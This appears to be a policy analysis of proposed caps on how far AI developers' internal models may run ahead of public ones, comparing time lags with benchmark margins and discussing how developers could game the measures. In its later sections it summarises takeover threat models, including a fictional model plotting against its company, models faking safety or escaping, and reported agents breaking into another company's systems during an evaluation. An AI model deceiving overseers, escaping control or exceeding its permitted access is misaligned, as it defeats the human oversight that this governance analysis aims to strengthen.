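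o3-preview also cost far more to run than the others, which points to price as another way round a cap. A developer could charge a thousand dollars for each answer, or allow each customer ten questions a day. The model would be public in the sense that anyone could pay for it, and useless for any large project. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in how much computing power companies and the public spend on the same AIs at something like 10,000 times. That is a loose figure, but even a difference of a hundred times would matter for AI research, where much of the work consists of running many experiments. A drafter could deal with some of this by comparing scores at a fixed cost per task, at the price a customer pays.

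A cap could count a model as public only if people can download its weights, not just use it through a company's servers. In 2024 TIME reported Epoch AI's estimate that the best models people could download and modify were about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Under this definition, the gap in 2024 would have been about a year, even between models that the public could already use.

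### Testing when a low score pays

Developers normally want their newest model to score as high as possible. Under a capability-margin cap, a developer would want its internal model to score low and its public model to score high. It could train the public model on problems like those in the test, and put little effort into getting the internal model to perform at its best.

The software around a model can change its score by more than most margins would allow. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that a player has to work out by trial and error. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The weights were the same, so the whole difference of 37.2 points came from the software and its settings. If a developer tested its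 internal model the first way and its public model the second way, the internal model could appear to be behind even if it was 30 points ahead.

Testing both models with the same software would prevent that trick, but it would miss any real advantage employees get from having better software than customers. A well-designed rule would probably require two tests, one of the bare models under equal conditions and one of each model with the software its users have.

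### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best reproduce the observed results. This puts models on the same scale even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, which would suit a cap because the internal and public models may be months apart.

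Anthropic already computes its own version of the index, AECI, for models that outsiders can't use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used those scores to estimate a speed-up of 1.9 in their growth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result depends a lot on the analyst's choices. These ranges give some idea of the error in the scores' growth, but they don't measure the error in a single score.

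Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure for the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card because METR included newer models that were still internal. This is about as close as anyone outside the company has come to measuring the gap, but the public still can't calculate it in benchmark points. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models but "redacted a lot" of the report, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

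The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate real improvement for that reason. A single score can also hide a model's strength in one field. Suppose an index were a plain average over four fields, and the public model scored 100 in each. An internal model that scored 140 in AI research and 95 in the other three would average 106.25 and comply with a cap that allowed a 10-point gap. Mowshowitz has suggested that Model 2 could be highly specialised for internal tasks, in which case an average would understate its value to Anthropic.

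### Time horizon

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ordinary readers can understand a time horizon, but not an index score.

The size of the gap can depend on which success rate is used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, the longest METR had recorded by December 2025. At 80% success its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If Opus 4.5 had been an internal model under a cap, it would have been well ahead of older public models at 50% success but about level with them at 80%.

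The error grows as models outrun the tasks. For Opus 4.5 the upper end of METR's interval was already above 20 hours, which METR put down to limited data. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on that model, started from its rise in ECI and converted the rise into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. From about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the model before it, that gives:

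*12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.*

This is well outside METR's interval. The conversion may be unreliable at such lengths, or METR's tasks may have been too short to measure everything the model could do. Either way, if a developer could choose between the two measures, its choice would greatly change the size of the gap.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to spend weeks on them. They are also easier to game in one respect, because so few exist that a developer could lengthen its public model's horizon considerably by training it on similar tasks.

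### Tests in a single field

A cap could rely on separate tests of hacking, biology or AI research. These would show differences that are lost in an average, including the weaker cyber performance of Fable 5 and the public Astra. A drafter could also set a different margin for each area, such as a wide one for poetry and a narrow one for AI research.

Good tests of this kind are scarce and quickly stop being useful. METR (2026) found that most benchmarks for AI research report no human baseline, or only a score for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours, and that the problems often don't resemble work at the frontier. An AI model may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have already refined. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task tests no longer registered gains in capability. If both models get the maximum score on a test, the measured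 gap is zero even if one model is more capable.

There are few tests at the highest difficulty, so chance can distort the measured gap. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. With so few attempts, a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 9% to 99%. If a public model solved none of the three, that would not be enough to prove it was worse.

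### Measured speed-up of AI research

Supporters of a cap worry mainly about how much faster a developer can build its next model, so the most direct measure of the gap would be that speedup. An ideal experiment would randomly give some researchers the internal model and others the public one, then compare how much each group got done. Such experiments are hard to do well. METR describes the effect of AI help on researchers as very difficult to estimate accurately, even when the comparison is only with no AI help.

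Three estimates for Anthropic show how widely the results can differ. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Mythos 5. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR's index showed the company as a whole improving its models 1.9 times as fast, and METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

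The poll puts an unreleased model and the weights behind Fable 5 on the same scale, and the unreleased model comes out twice as useful. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and an employee who writes code six times as fast may still spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish. Under a cap, employees would also know which answer suited their employer, which could bias the results.

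A legal threshold would add pressure on how developers word their estimates. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The confidential version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged the true figure might be above two. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions fit the evidence, but under a cap of two, "less than two" would have meant compliance and "roughly two" a possible breach.

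### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The evaluator takes text that the model did not see in training, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model assign a probability to each possible next token. The score depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next:

*log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over all the tokens.*

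A perfect predictor would score 0. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a shared measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published scores for OpenAI's models on its internal code, and suggested common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor AI systems better. Those limits would apply to capability itself, but a cap on the gap could use the same measure. Microsoft followed with a score for its MAI-2 Base model. The right-hand column below converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

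| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in perplexity have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Perplexity also needs no human baseline, and models can't reach a perfect score on it the way they now do on benchmarks. But some text is unpredictable even in principle, so perplexity has a lower limit, and nobody knows what it is. As models approach that limit, Pachocki expects the same improvement in perplexity to correspond to a larger gain in intelligence, so a fixed margin in perplexity would gradually permit a wider gap between internal and public models.

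Perplexity's serious weakness is that it measures only pretraining. Pachocki writes that training a model to reason step by step before it answers improves the model drastically but does not lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2 internal and left the public with GPT-4, perplexity would have shown almost no gap between them. A developer could evade a cap based on perplexity just by putting its effort into the later stages of training.

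Comparing models from different developers is harder than comparing two from the same developer. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.8 per token, while another's splits it into 200 and its model averages 1.0. Both models have a total loss of 200, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the second looks worse per token. Dividing the total by the passage's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens would fix this. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Other companies would need a common text that none of them had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret.

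### How small a gap could anyone detect?

Both scores contain error, so the gap between them contains more than either. If each has a standard error *s* and the errors are independent, then a measured gap has to exceed

*1.96 × √(s² + s²) ≈ 2.8 × s*

before an evaluator can be 95% confident that the models differ at all. Take a test of 200 tasks on which a model succeeds about 70% of the time. Its standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and the smallest detectable gap is about 9. To halve that, the evaluator needs four times as many tasks.

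Even the largest known jump in time horizon is hard to prove. METR's interval for the early Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, includes Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If two models both had errors of that size, one would need a horizon about 3.7 times the other's before an evaluator could rule out chance. Giving both models the same tasks helps, because an unusually hard task lowers both scores. If that made the two errors correlate at 0.8, the ratio needed would fall to about 1.8. A step like the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2, which Anthropic called "somewhat more capable", could easily be smaller than that.

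Perplexity can detect much smaller differences, since a test can include millions of tokens. If the values of −ln *p* had a standard deviation of 1.5, a million independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.0015, while the difference between MAI-2 Base and OpenAI's 0.76 model is about 0.06. Real tokens are not independent, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small, so its published scores are less precise than this. Perplexity is still probably both the most precise of the five measures and the one that misses the most. The speed-up of AI research is the most relevant to the purpose of a cap, but estimates of it at one company range from about 2 to 12.

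Using several measures together would cover more of what matters, but it would require deciding how many of them must show a breach. If a breach on any one of five independent tests counted, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer exactly at the permitted margin would fail at least one test 23% of the time. If a breach had to show up on all five, a developer could avoid being found in breach by gaming just one.

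The rule would also have to specify who has the burden of proof. With a margin of 6 index points and a standard error of 1.5 on each score, the measured gap is uncertain by about 4 points either way. A regulator that had to prove a breach could act only if the measured gap were above 10 points, while a developer that had to prove compliance would have to keep it below 2. In this example, the burden of proof matters more than the margin. If the margin were under about 4 points, a developer couldn't prove compliance even if its two models were identical.

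## Should the limit be a time lag or a capability margin?

A time lag is easier to administer than a capability margin because measuring it doesn't require a benchmark. But the two limits respond differently when the pace of AI progress changes. At the recent pace, a three-month lag and a margin of 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allow almost the same gap. If progress became three times as fast, the three-month lag would allow a gap of more than 11 points, while the 4-point margin would allow a lag of only about a month.

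### Converting days into points

Suppose a developer's models improve at a steady rate *r*, and its staff always use the newest one. If the public must get each new level of capability within a lag *L* of the staff getting it, the public is never further behind than the progress made in that time:

*largest gap ≈ r × L.*

With a margin *M*, the developer can wait only until progress has used the margin up:

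*longest lag ≈ M ÷ r.*

Both formulas assume that a new checkpoint doesn't restart the clock.

The best available figure for *r* is the trend in public models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The table applies both rates and two faster, assumed rates.

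| Progress in ECI points a year | Gap that a three-month lag allows | Lag that a 4-point margin allows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (before April 2024) | 2 points | 6 months |
| 15 (after April 2024) | 3.75 points | 3.2 months |
| 28.5 (assumed: 1.9 times the recent pace) | 7.1 points | 51 days |
| 45 (assumed: three times the recent pace) | 11.25 points | 32 days |

The 1.9 figure is METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, so applying it to the whole industry is a guess. The tripled pace is only an illustration.

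In Epoch AI's scores, 11.25 points is nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the tripled pace, a developer could have an internal model 11.25 points ahead of its public one and still comply with a three-month cap.

The change in 2024 would already have caused this problem. A three-month limit chosen in 2023 to allow a gap of about 2 points would have allowed nearly twice that a year later.

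### The same conversion for time horizons

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the gap between two models is a ratio. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months allows a ratio of

*2^(L ÷ d).*

The data-visualisation group Globaia puts the horizon's current doubling time at four months. At that rate, a three-month lag allows the internal model a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the public one's. If the horizon doubled every month, which is again an assumption, the same lag would allow a ratio of 8. The public might then have a model that could do a day's work on its own while the company's staff had one that could do more than a week's.

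A margin for time horizons should therefore be a ratio too. If the best internal model may have at most twice the horizon of the best public one, the developer can wait four months at the current pace and one month at the faster pace.

With a margin set in hours, the permitted lag would shrink even if progress never sped up. Suppose the margin is 10 hours and the time horizon doubles every four months. When the internal model reaches 16 hours, the public one must be at 6 hours, so the permitted lag is nearly six months. When the internal model reaches 160 hours, the public one must be at 150, and the permitted lag is 11 days. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of time horizons before looking for trends, which turns equal ratios into equal distances. A drafter could do the same by setting the margin as a ratio.

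How quickly a capability margin tightens also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90% on the ECI but only 40% on METR's time horizons. Under a fixed margin, that acceleration would have cut the permitted lag by almost half on the ECI and by less than a third on time horizons.

### What happens when research speeds up

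The gap itself affects the pace of progress, and a time-lag cap doesn't stop AI research automation from speeding that progress up. Under a three-month cap, the developer's staff have three months alone with each new model, which speeds up their research. The next three months then produce a larger capability gap than the last, at the time when the cap's supporters would most want to limit it.

Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, quantifies this for software research. The post is about outside safety researchers, but the same arithmetic applies to the general public. If AI's effect on research speed doubled at regular intervals, a fixed lag would always leave outsiders behind by the same factor. Nardo expects each doubling to take less time than the last, so the factor would grow.

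The post illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. In June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast and a model three months older makes it perhaps twice as fast, so insiders have an advantage of a factor of about 1.4. By February 2029 the speed-ups are 84 and 9, and by May they are 1,700 and 84. The insiders' advantage has then grown to a factor of about 20, with the same three-month lag.

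These figures reflect one forecast of extremely fast progress, and Nardo put question marks beside the lagged figures for 2028. Nardo also thinks the figures overstate the gap for outside groups, because AI would speed up their work less than it speeds up software research. The figures are less certain than the general point that any acceleration in progress would make a fixed lag matter more.

Under a capability-margin cap, by contrast, a developer reaches its 4-point limit sooner as progress speeds up. It must then either release a better model or stop its staff from moving to a stronger one. However fast the company could go, its researchers never work with a model more than 4 points better than the public's. This is the main argument for a margin among people who most fear a runaway lead.

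The argument reverses when progress slows. At 5 points a year, a 4-point margin would let a developer keep a model internal for more than nine months. Unlike a 90-day limit, a margin also depends on an index that may change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a new statistical method for the ECI on November 4, 2026. After a change like that, a regulator would have to check whether 4 points still represented the same capability gap.

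A regulator could combine the two by recalculating the permitted lag every quarter as *M* divided by the latest measured pace of progress. Developers would have a clear deadline that shortened as progress sped up. But an acceleration would show up in public scores only after the resulting models were released. If the pace tripled just after the regulator had set a lag of 97 days, the gap could reach 12 points before the next adjustment took effect.

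### The gap between releases

So far we have assumed that the public receives each improvement after a constant delay. In practice, developers release models at intervals, so the gap grows between releases and shrinks at each one.

Suppose internal models improve by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and each model goes on sale a month after staff first use it. Just after a release, the gap is 1.25 points. If the next release comes two months later, the gap climbs to 3.75 points before the release returns it to 1.25. If the next release comes five months later, the gap climbs to 7.5 points, even though each model still goes on sale a month after staff first use it.

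With *V* for the delay before a model's release and *T* for the time between releases, the gap just before a release is

*r × (V + T).*

A three-month cap therefore requires *V* and *T* to add up to no more than three months. A developer that takes one month to prepare a model for release has to release one at least every two months. OpenAI has roughly kept to that schedule. In Epoch AI's data, it set six successive company records between August 2025 and April 2026, 28 to 65 days apart.

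Frequent releases also let public models improve in smaller steps. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a sudden jump in public models could leave society less prepared than steady improvement would. A margin cap limits most such jumps, because a developer that releases its best internal model can't raise the public level by more than the margin.

Internal models don't improve smoothly either, and one large step can exceed a capability margin on the first day of internal use. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. When Anthropic's staff began using it on February 24, 2026, the company's best public model was Opus 4.6, with an ECI score of 155.0. If Mythos Preview would have scored 162.5, the same as Fable 5, the gap that day was 7.5 points. It fell to 6.6 when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, to 4.8 with Opus 4.8 in May, and to zero with Fable 5 on June 9.

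Anthropic would have breached a 90-day cap for only the last 15 days, but a 4-point margin for all 105. To avoid breaching the margin, it would have had to release a model scoring at least 158.5 before its staff began using Mythos Preview. The scores are uncertain by several points and Fable 5 is a later model, so the true gap may have been smaller. Even so, the results under the two caps would have been very different, although the caps looked equivalent at the average pace at the time.

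If a new model would exceed the capability margin, a developer may be able to stay within it by releasing an intermediate model first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 4.8 points more than GPT-5 Pro, its best public model until then. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day as the ordinary GPT-5.2, which scored between the two. Under a 4-point margin, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.2 first and then let its staff use the Pro version, which was 1.8 points ahead.

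### Testing time sets a floor

A developer that tests a model properly can't release it immediately. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for evaluation teams to test for most serious risks with most test methods. That is four weeks, and fixing any problems the tests find would take more time.

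At 15 points a year, models improve by about 1.2 points during 28 days of testing, which is well within a 4-point margin. At the assumed pace of 45 points a year, they improve by about 3.5 points during testing, and the developer would have to release a model every four days to stay within the margin. Above about 52 points a year, they would improve by more than 4 points before testing ended. A 90-day lag leaves the developer 62 days after testing to release a model, however fast models improve.

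The calculation measures the gap from when staff begin using the model, and testing usually happens after that. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes companies deploying models internally for weeks or months of testing and refinement before a possible release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) already recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. If a developer also completed its release tests at that stage, the 28 days would add nothing to the gap, but its staff would wait four weeks for each new model.

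Outside testers often get much less time than the code recommends. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of published testing periods, includes three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute to test Claude Opus 4.6 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio to test GPT-5.5. METR got its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. Many other tests have no published length.

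If the list is roughly right, developers already cut outside testing short for commercial reasons. A tight margin would give them a legal reason as well, and the pressure would be greatest when models were improving fastest. A cap could guard against this by setting a minimum testing period alongside the maximum gap. A developer that couldn't meet both would have to delay giving its own staff the model.

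Small, frequent releases might not each need a full four weeks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* allows lighter treatment for a model that is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, if it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, or only slightly higher with no material added risk. The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. Otherwise, a developer could compare each small release only with the one before and eventually reach a much stronger model that nobody has fully tested.

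### How a developer could comply

Suppose a developer's models improve at the assumed 45 points a year, and the developer needs up to 60 days to release each new level of capability to the public after its own staff get it. The gap between its internal and public models would reach 7.4 points, which breaches a 4-point margin.

The developer could release sooner, cutting the delay from 60 days to 32. Some of the reduction might come from releasing more often or running several tests at once, but much of it could come from testing less.

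A developer could shorten the gap by delaying internal use. If staff got each new model 28 days after it was ready, and the public still got it on day 60, staff would be only 32 days ahead. Researchers would have weaker tools in the meantime, so progress would probably slow and the necessary wait would shrink.

The developer could instead slow training, by giving new models less computing power or starting them later. If it kept the 60-day lag, the 4-point cap would limit its progress to about 24 points a year, a little over half its previous pace.

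The same developer would comply with a 90-day lag without changing anything. If it took 120 days to release a model, it could release sooner or hold back internal use, as it could under a capability margin. Slowing training wouldn't help with a model that staff were already using, because the deadline would still be day 90, however close the next model was to being finished.

A developer could comply with a cap by releasing models sooner, delaying internal use, or training more slowly. Which it chooses matters to anyone who supports a cap for its effect on the speed of AI progress. Earlier release gives the public stronger models without slowing internal research, while the other two options slow the developer's own work. Any of the three would satisfy the cap, so a legislator who wanted slower progress would need a separate rule to require it. A developer with a model too dangerous to release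 could use only the two slower options, unless the law made an exception.

### Using both limits, or no lag at all

A rule could set both a lag and a margin and apply whichever is reached first, so the longest permitted delay would be the smaller of *L* and *M ÷ r*. With a lag of three months and a margin of 4 points, the two limits are equal when progress is 16 points a year, just above the recent pace. The lag applies when progress is slower than that, which prevents a developer from withholding a model indefinitely because progress has stalled. If progress accelerates past 16 points a year, the margin keeps the gap from exceeding 4 points.

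The rule would have to require developers to meet both limits. If meeting either were enough, a developer could choose the looser one each time, using the margin when progress was slow and the lag when it was fast. At 45 points a year, the three-month lag would allow a gap of 11.25 points, and the margin would not constrain the developer.

A combined rule still needs a reliable capability score, which is hard to produce, but the time limit would apply even if the score failed. A developer that made its internal model look weak would gain at most three months, whereas under a margin alone it could gain years. A combined rule therefore looks better than either limit alone, provided the margin is wide enough to leave time for testing.

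The release-before-use rule in *Beware delaying public deployment* sets *L* to zero. The gap in research tools, *r* × *L*, is then zero at any pace, so an acceleration can't widen it and nobody has to measure *r*. The developer has to finish testing before its researchers can use the model, so four weeks of testing delays the company's research by four weeks instead of giving it a four-week head start.

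The rule covers only models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, so it could take over from an ordinary time-lag cap. Developers might get a 90-day lag for most models and no lag for those above a set level of research ability. That would tighten the cap at about the point where progress is likely to accelerate, and it would require one judgement about each model instead of a continuous comparison of scores. But developers would have a strong incentive to keep a model's measured ability just below the threshold to retain the 90-day lag.

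Other versions of zero lag differ in who gets access and for what. Internal model transparency, the proposal in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, sets the lag at zero for rival developers but leaves it unlimited for the public. Kokotajlo has suggested that if any employee can use a model, the public must be able to use it too. Taken literally, this rule leaves no time for testing before release, because the testers are employees. A workable version would have to give testers access first and stop them from using the model for anything else.

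## Would a cap stop one developer from pulling ahead in secret?

A cap would make it harder for one developer to build a long lead in secret. It would help most while AI speeds up research only moderately, as it seems to now. If AI made research dozens of times as fast, a public release three months behind the internal one would come too late, and rivals with less computing power would fall behind even if they had the same tools.

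### How a secret lead could grow

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the danger in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research. They describe researchers as an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. A company that automates part of their work gets better models sooner, and those models speed up its research further. Selling access would give competitors the same tool, so the better a model is at research, the stronger the company's reason to keep it in-house. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect this incentive to grow as models approach human performance on technical work.

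Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed-up with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They take an estimate that efficiency improves threefold each year and imagine an internal model that raises this to ninefold. A year's progress then takes six months, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. The pace has therefore doubled, though their report calls it a tripling, and a doubling is close to METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic.

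A company that wants much more computing power has to buy chips and build data centres, which outsiders can see. Better software requires neither, so Stix and colleagues warn that a developer's progress might accelerate rapidly without outsiders noticing.

The last step is turning better models into power. A company can copy AI workers by the million and run them day and night, so it could outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry. Regulators would still work at human speed, and there would be few employees left to strike. The company might also have cyberweapons and intelligence analysis that only states have now. In the report's most extreme example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model and use it to pursue their own ends, perhaps eventually against an elected government. Such a coup would need very few people to cooperate, unlike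 a traditional one.

The least plausible part of this scenario is probably the secrecy. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several reasons why a company might fail to hide an intelligence explosion, meaning a burst of extremely fast AI progress. The company may need customers to help improve its models, investors want to see growth, and employees talk. But the post also argues that a small team could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't go home and talk about their work. A data centre running internal agents also looks much like one serving customers. The post concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

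Competition can also push developers to release their models. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI kept its o1 model secret for ten months, but companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing because rivals are so close. Anthropic's Model 2 and OpenAI's mathematics model don't fit that pattern, but their developers disclosed that they exist, so these are cases of exclusive use without much secrecy.

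### The argument as a story

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a fictional scenario in which one company automates its research and ends up with superintelligence. Its events show only what its authors find plausible, but it gives dates and speeds for each step, so readers can work out what a cap would have changed.

The fictional company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In early 2026 it releases Agent-1 after competitors have matched its previous public model. In January 2027 it keeps Agent-2 in-house. Its official reason is that the model is dangerous, but it also wants to focus on its own research. A small group at the company, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't, because OpenBrain's agreement to share models with it before deployment covered only external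 deployment.

The table shows when OpenBrain starts using each model, how much the model speeds up its algorithmic research, and when a 90-day time-lag cap would have required the model's release.

| Model | Internal use | Research speed | Public release in the story, up to October 2027 | Deadline under a 90-day cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | None | April 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | July 2027, in a weaker version | June 2027 |
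| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | None | December 2027 |

In the story, the other American companies don't approach OpenBrain's January level until July. They then ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. With a cap, they could have used Agent-2 itself in April and would have had three more months to make their case.

The cap would have done almost nothing in the autumn. It would not have forced a release until December, two months after the public first hears of Agent-4 through a memo that a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times. By December, in the version of the scenario where the company doesn't slow down, Agent-4's successor is already a superintelligence.

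The story also depends on one developer having a clear lead. In November 2026, Mills's sources described far more powerful unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If two companies have similar secret models, neither is far ahead of the other, although both may be well ahead of everyone else.

### The model that builds its successor

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the decisive moment in an AI takeover comes inside the company. It reduces the takeover to two steps. An internally deployed model first develops a more capable one, and the company then releases the new model to the public. If the new model can take over and has goals that would lead it to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats.

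The catastrophe happens after public release, but by then the successor's goals may already reflect those of the model that built it. A safety check at release could therefore come one generation too late. The check might also fail, because a model strong enough to take over could pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape. The company would also be under competitive pressure to release the model anyway.

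That is a good reason to examine a model before it does research, but a weaker reason for a time-lag cap, because the developer can use the model for research during the permitted lag. Outsiders would see the model before its successor exists only if building the successor takes longer than the lag.

In *AI 2027*, a 90-day cap would sometimes give outsiders time to study a model before its successor appeared. Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3, so outsiders would have about three months to study Agent-3 first. They might discover that it is honest only about things its training can check. Studying it wouldn't reveal Agent-4's plot against the company, because Agent-3 isn't plotting. Agent-4 needs only about three months to produce a superintelligent successor, so that work would be done by the time outsiders got Agent-4.

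The scenario also suggests that goals don't always pass from one model to the next. Agent-3 tries to make Agent-4 follow the company's specification but fails because it can't judge the result well enough. Only Agent-4 is skilled enough to set its successor's goals. If that is right, the most important model to examine is the first one that can reliably shape its successor, and a lag of weeks may be too long for that model. The release-before-use rule would let outsiders study it before the developer uses it.

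### Giving rivals the same tools

A cap could slow the growth of a developer's lead by giving rivals research tools close to the leader's. But that works only if rivals are allowed to use those tools for AI research, and Fable 5's safeguards send much of that work to an older model. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions such safeguards as a way to release models publicly without speeding up everyone's AI research. They would also protect the leader's advantage, so whoever drafts a cap has to choose between slowing rivals and helping them catch up.

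Rivals also need decent service. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) want to bar AI companies from discriminating unfairly on price, speed or quality against firms that build applications on their models. A cap would need a similar rule to protect competing AI developers.

### Letting outsiders see and test

A cap would also make a warning from inside a company easier to believe. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out that people could dismiss an employee's claim of astonishing progress as more AI hype. Under a cap, the employee would only need to show that staff had been using an unreleased model for longer than the permitted period, which is much easier to establish than an intelligence explosion.

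Governments could learn about internal models without a public release. Delaney and Acharya want companies to tell the US government about their most capable internal systems and how they use them. Stix and colleagues recommend testing models for hidden goals before internal use, sharing the results with selected government agencies, and setting up an oversight board inside each company. These measures would take effect before a 90-day deadline and wouldn't give the model to anyone who might misuse it.

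However, they would leave only a few officials to decide what to do. In *AI 2027*, the government sees Agent-2 in February 2027, is most interested in its use in cyberwarfare, and lets the race continue. Full public release would let many more people judge the danger.

The third benefit of release is outside testing. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outsiders with access to models as good as those used inside the developer could put billions of dollars' worth of AI labour into making AI go well. Safety researchers could study a model's behaviour and use the model itself to do that research.

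In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Supporters of internal model transparency argue that other developers' safety teams might have found the problem with access to the research model involved. But METR, which investigated, reported that the break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a cap that exempted models in testing might not have given outsiders the model in time.

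Outside testers would also be examining a different system from the one the developer uses internally. Stix and colleagues note that internal models may have weaker safeguards, along with permission to change code, training data or even the tools that monitor them. Testers who query the public version can't see what the internal version does with those permissions. To test that, they would need access to the company's own setup, which a rule about public release doesn't provide.

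### Would rivals free-ride?

Internal model transparency is supposed to weaken the incentive to automate research, because a developer would have to share its best research tools with its rivals. If Google DeepMind could use Anthropic's best coding model for its own work on science, it would benefit from Anthropic's spending, while Anthropic would get nothing from DeepMind's scientific data. Each company would prefer to let a rival pay for the next coding model. Supporters predict that all developers would spend less on such models, and that AI research would slow down without a direct limit on its pace.

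A cap could deter a company from building a better model if revenue from customers wouldn't cover the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better coding model costs $1 billion to build, would earn $700 million from customers, and would give the company a research lead worth another $600 million. Without a cap, the company would make $300 million, so it would build the model. If the cap made it share the model and sharing reduced the value of the lead to zero, it would lose $300 million, so it would wait for a rival to build one. But if customers would pay $1.2 billion, it would build the model anyway. This may be more likely, given how much coding models already earn.

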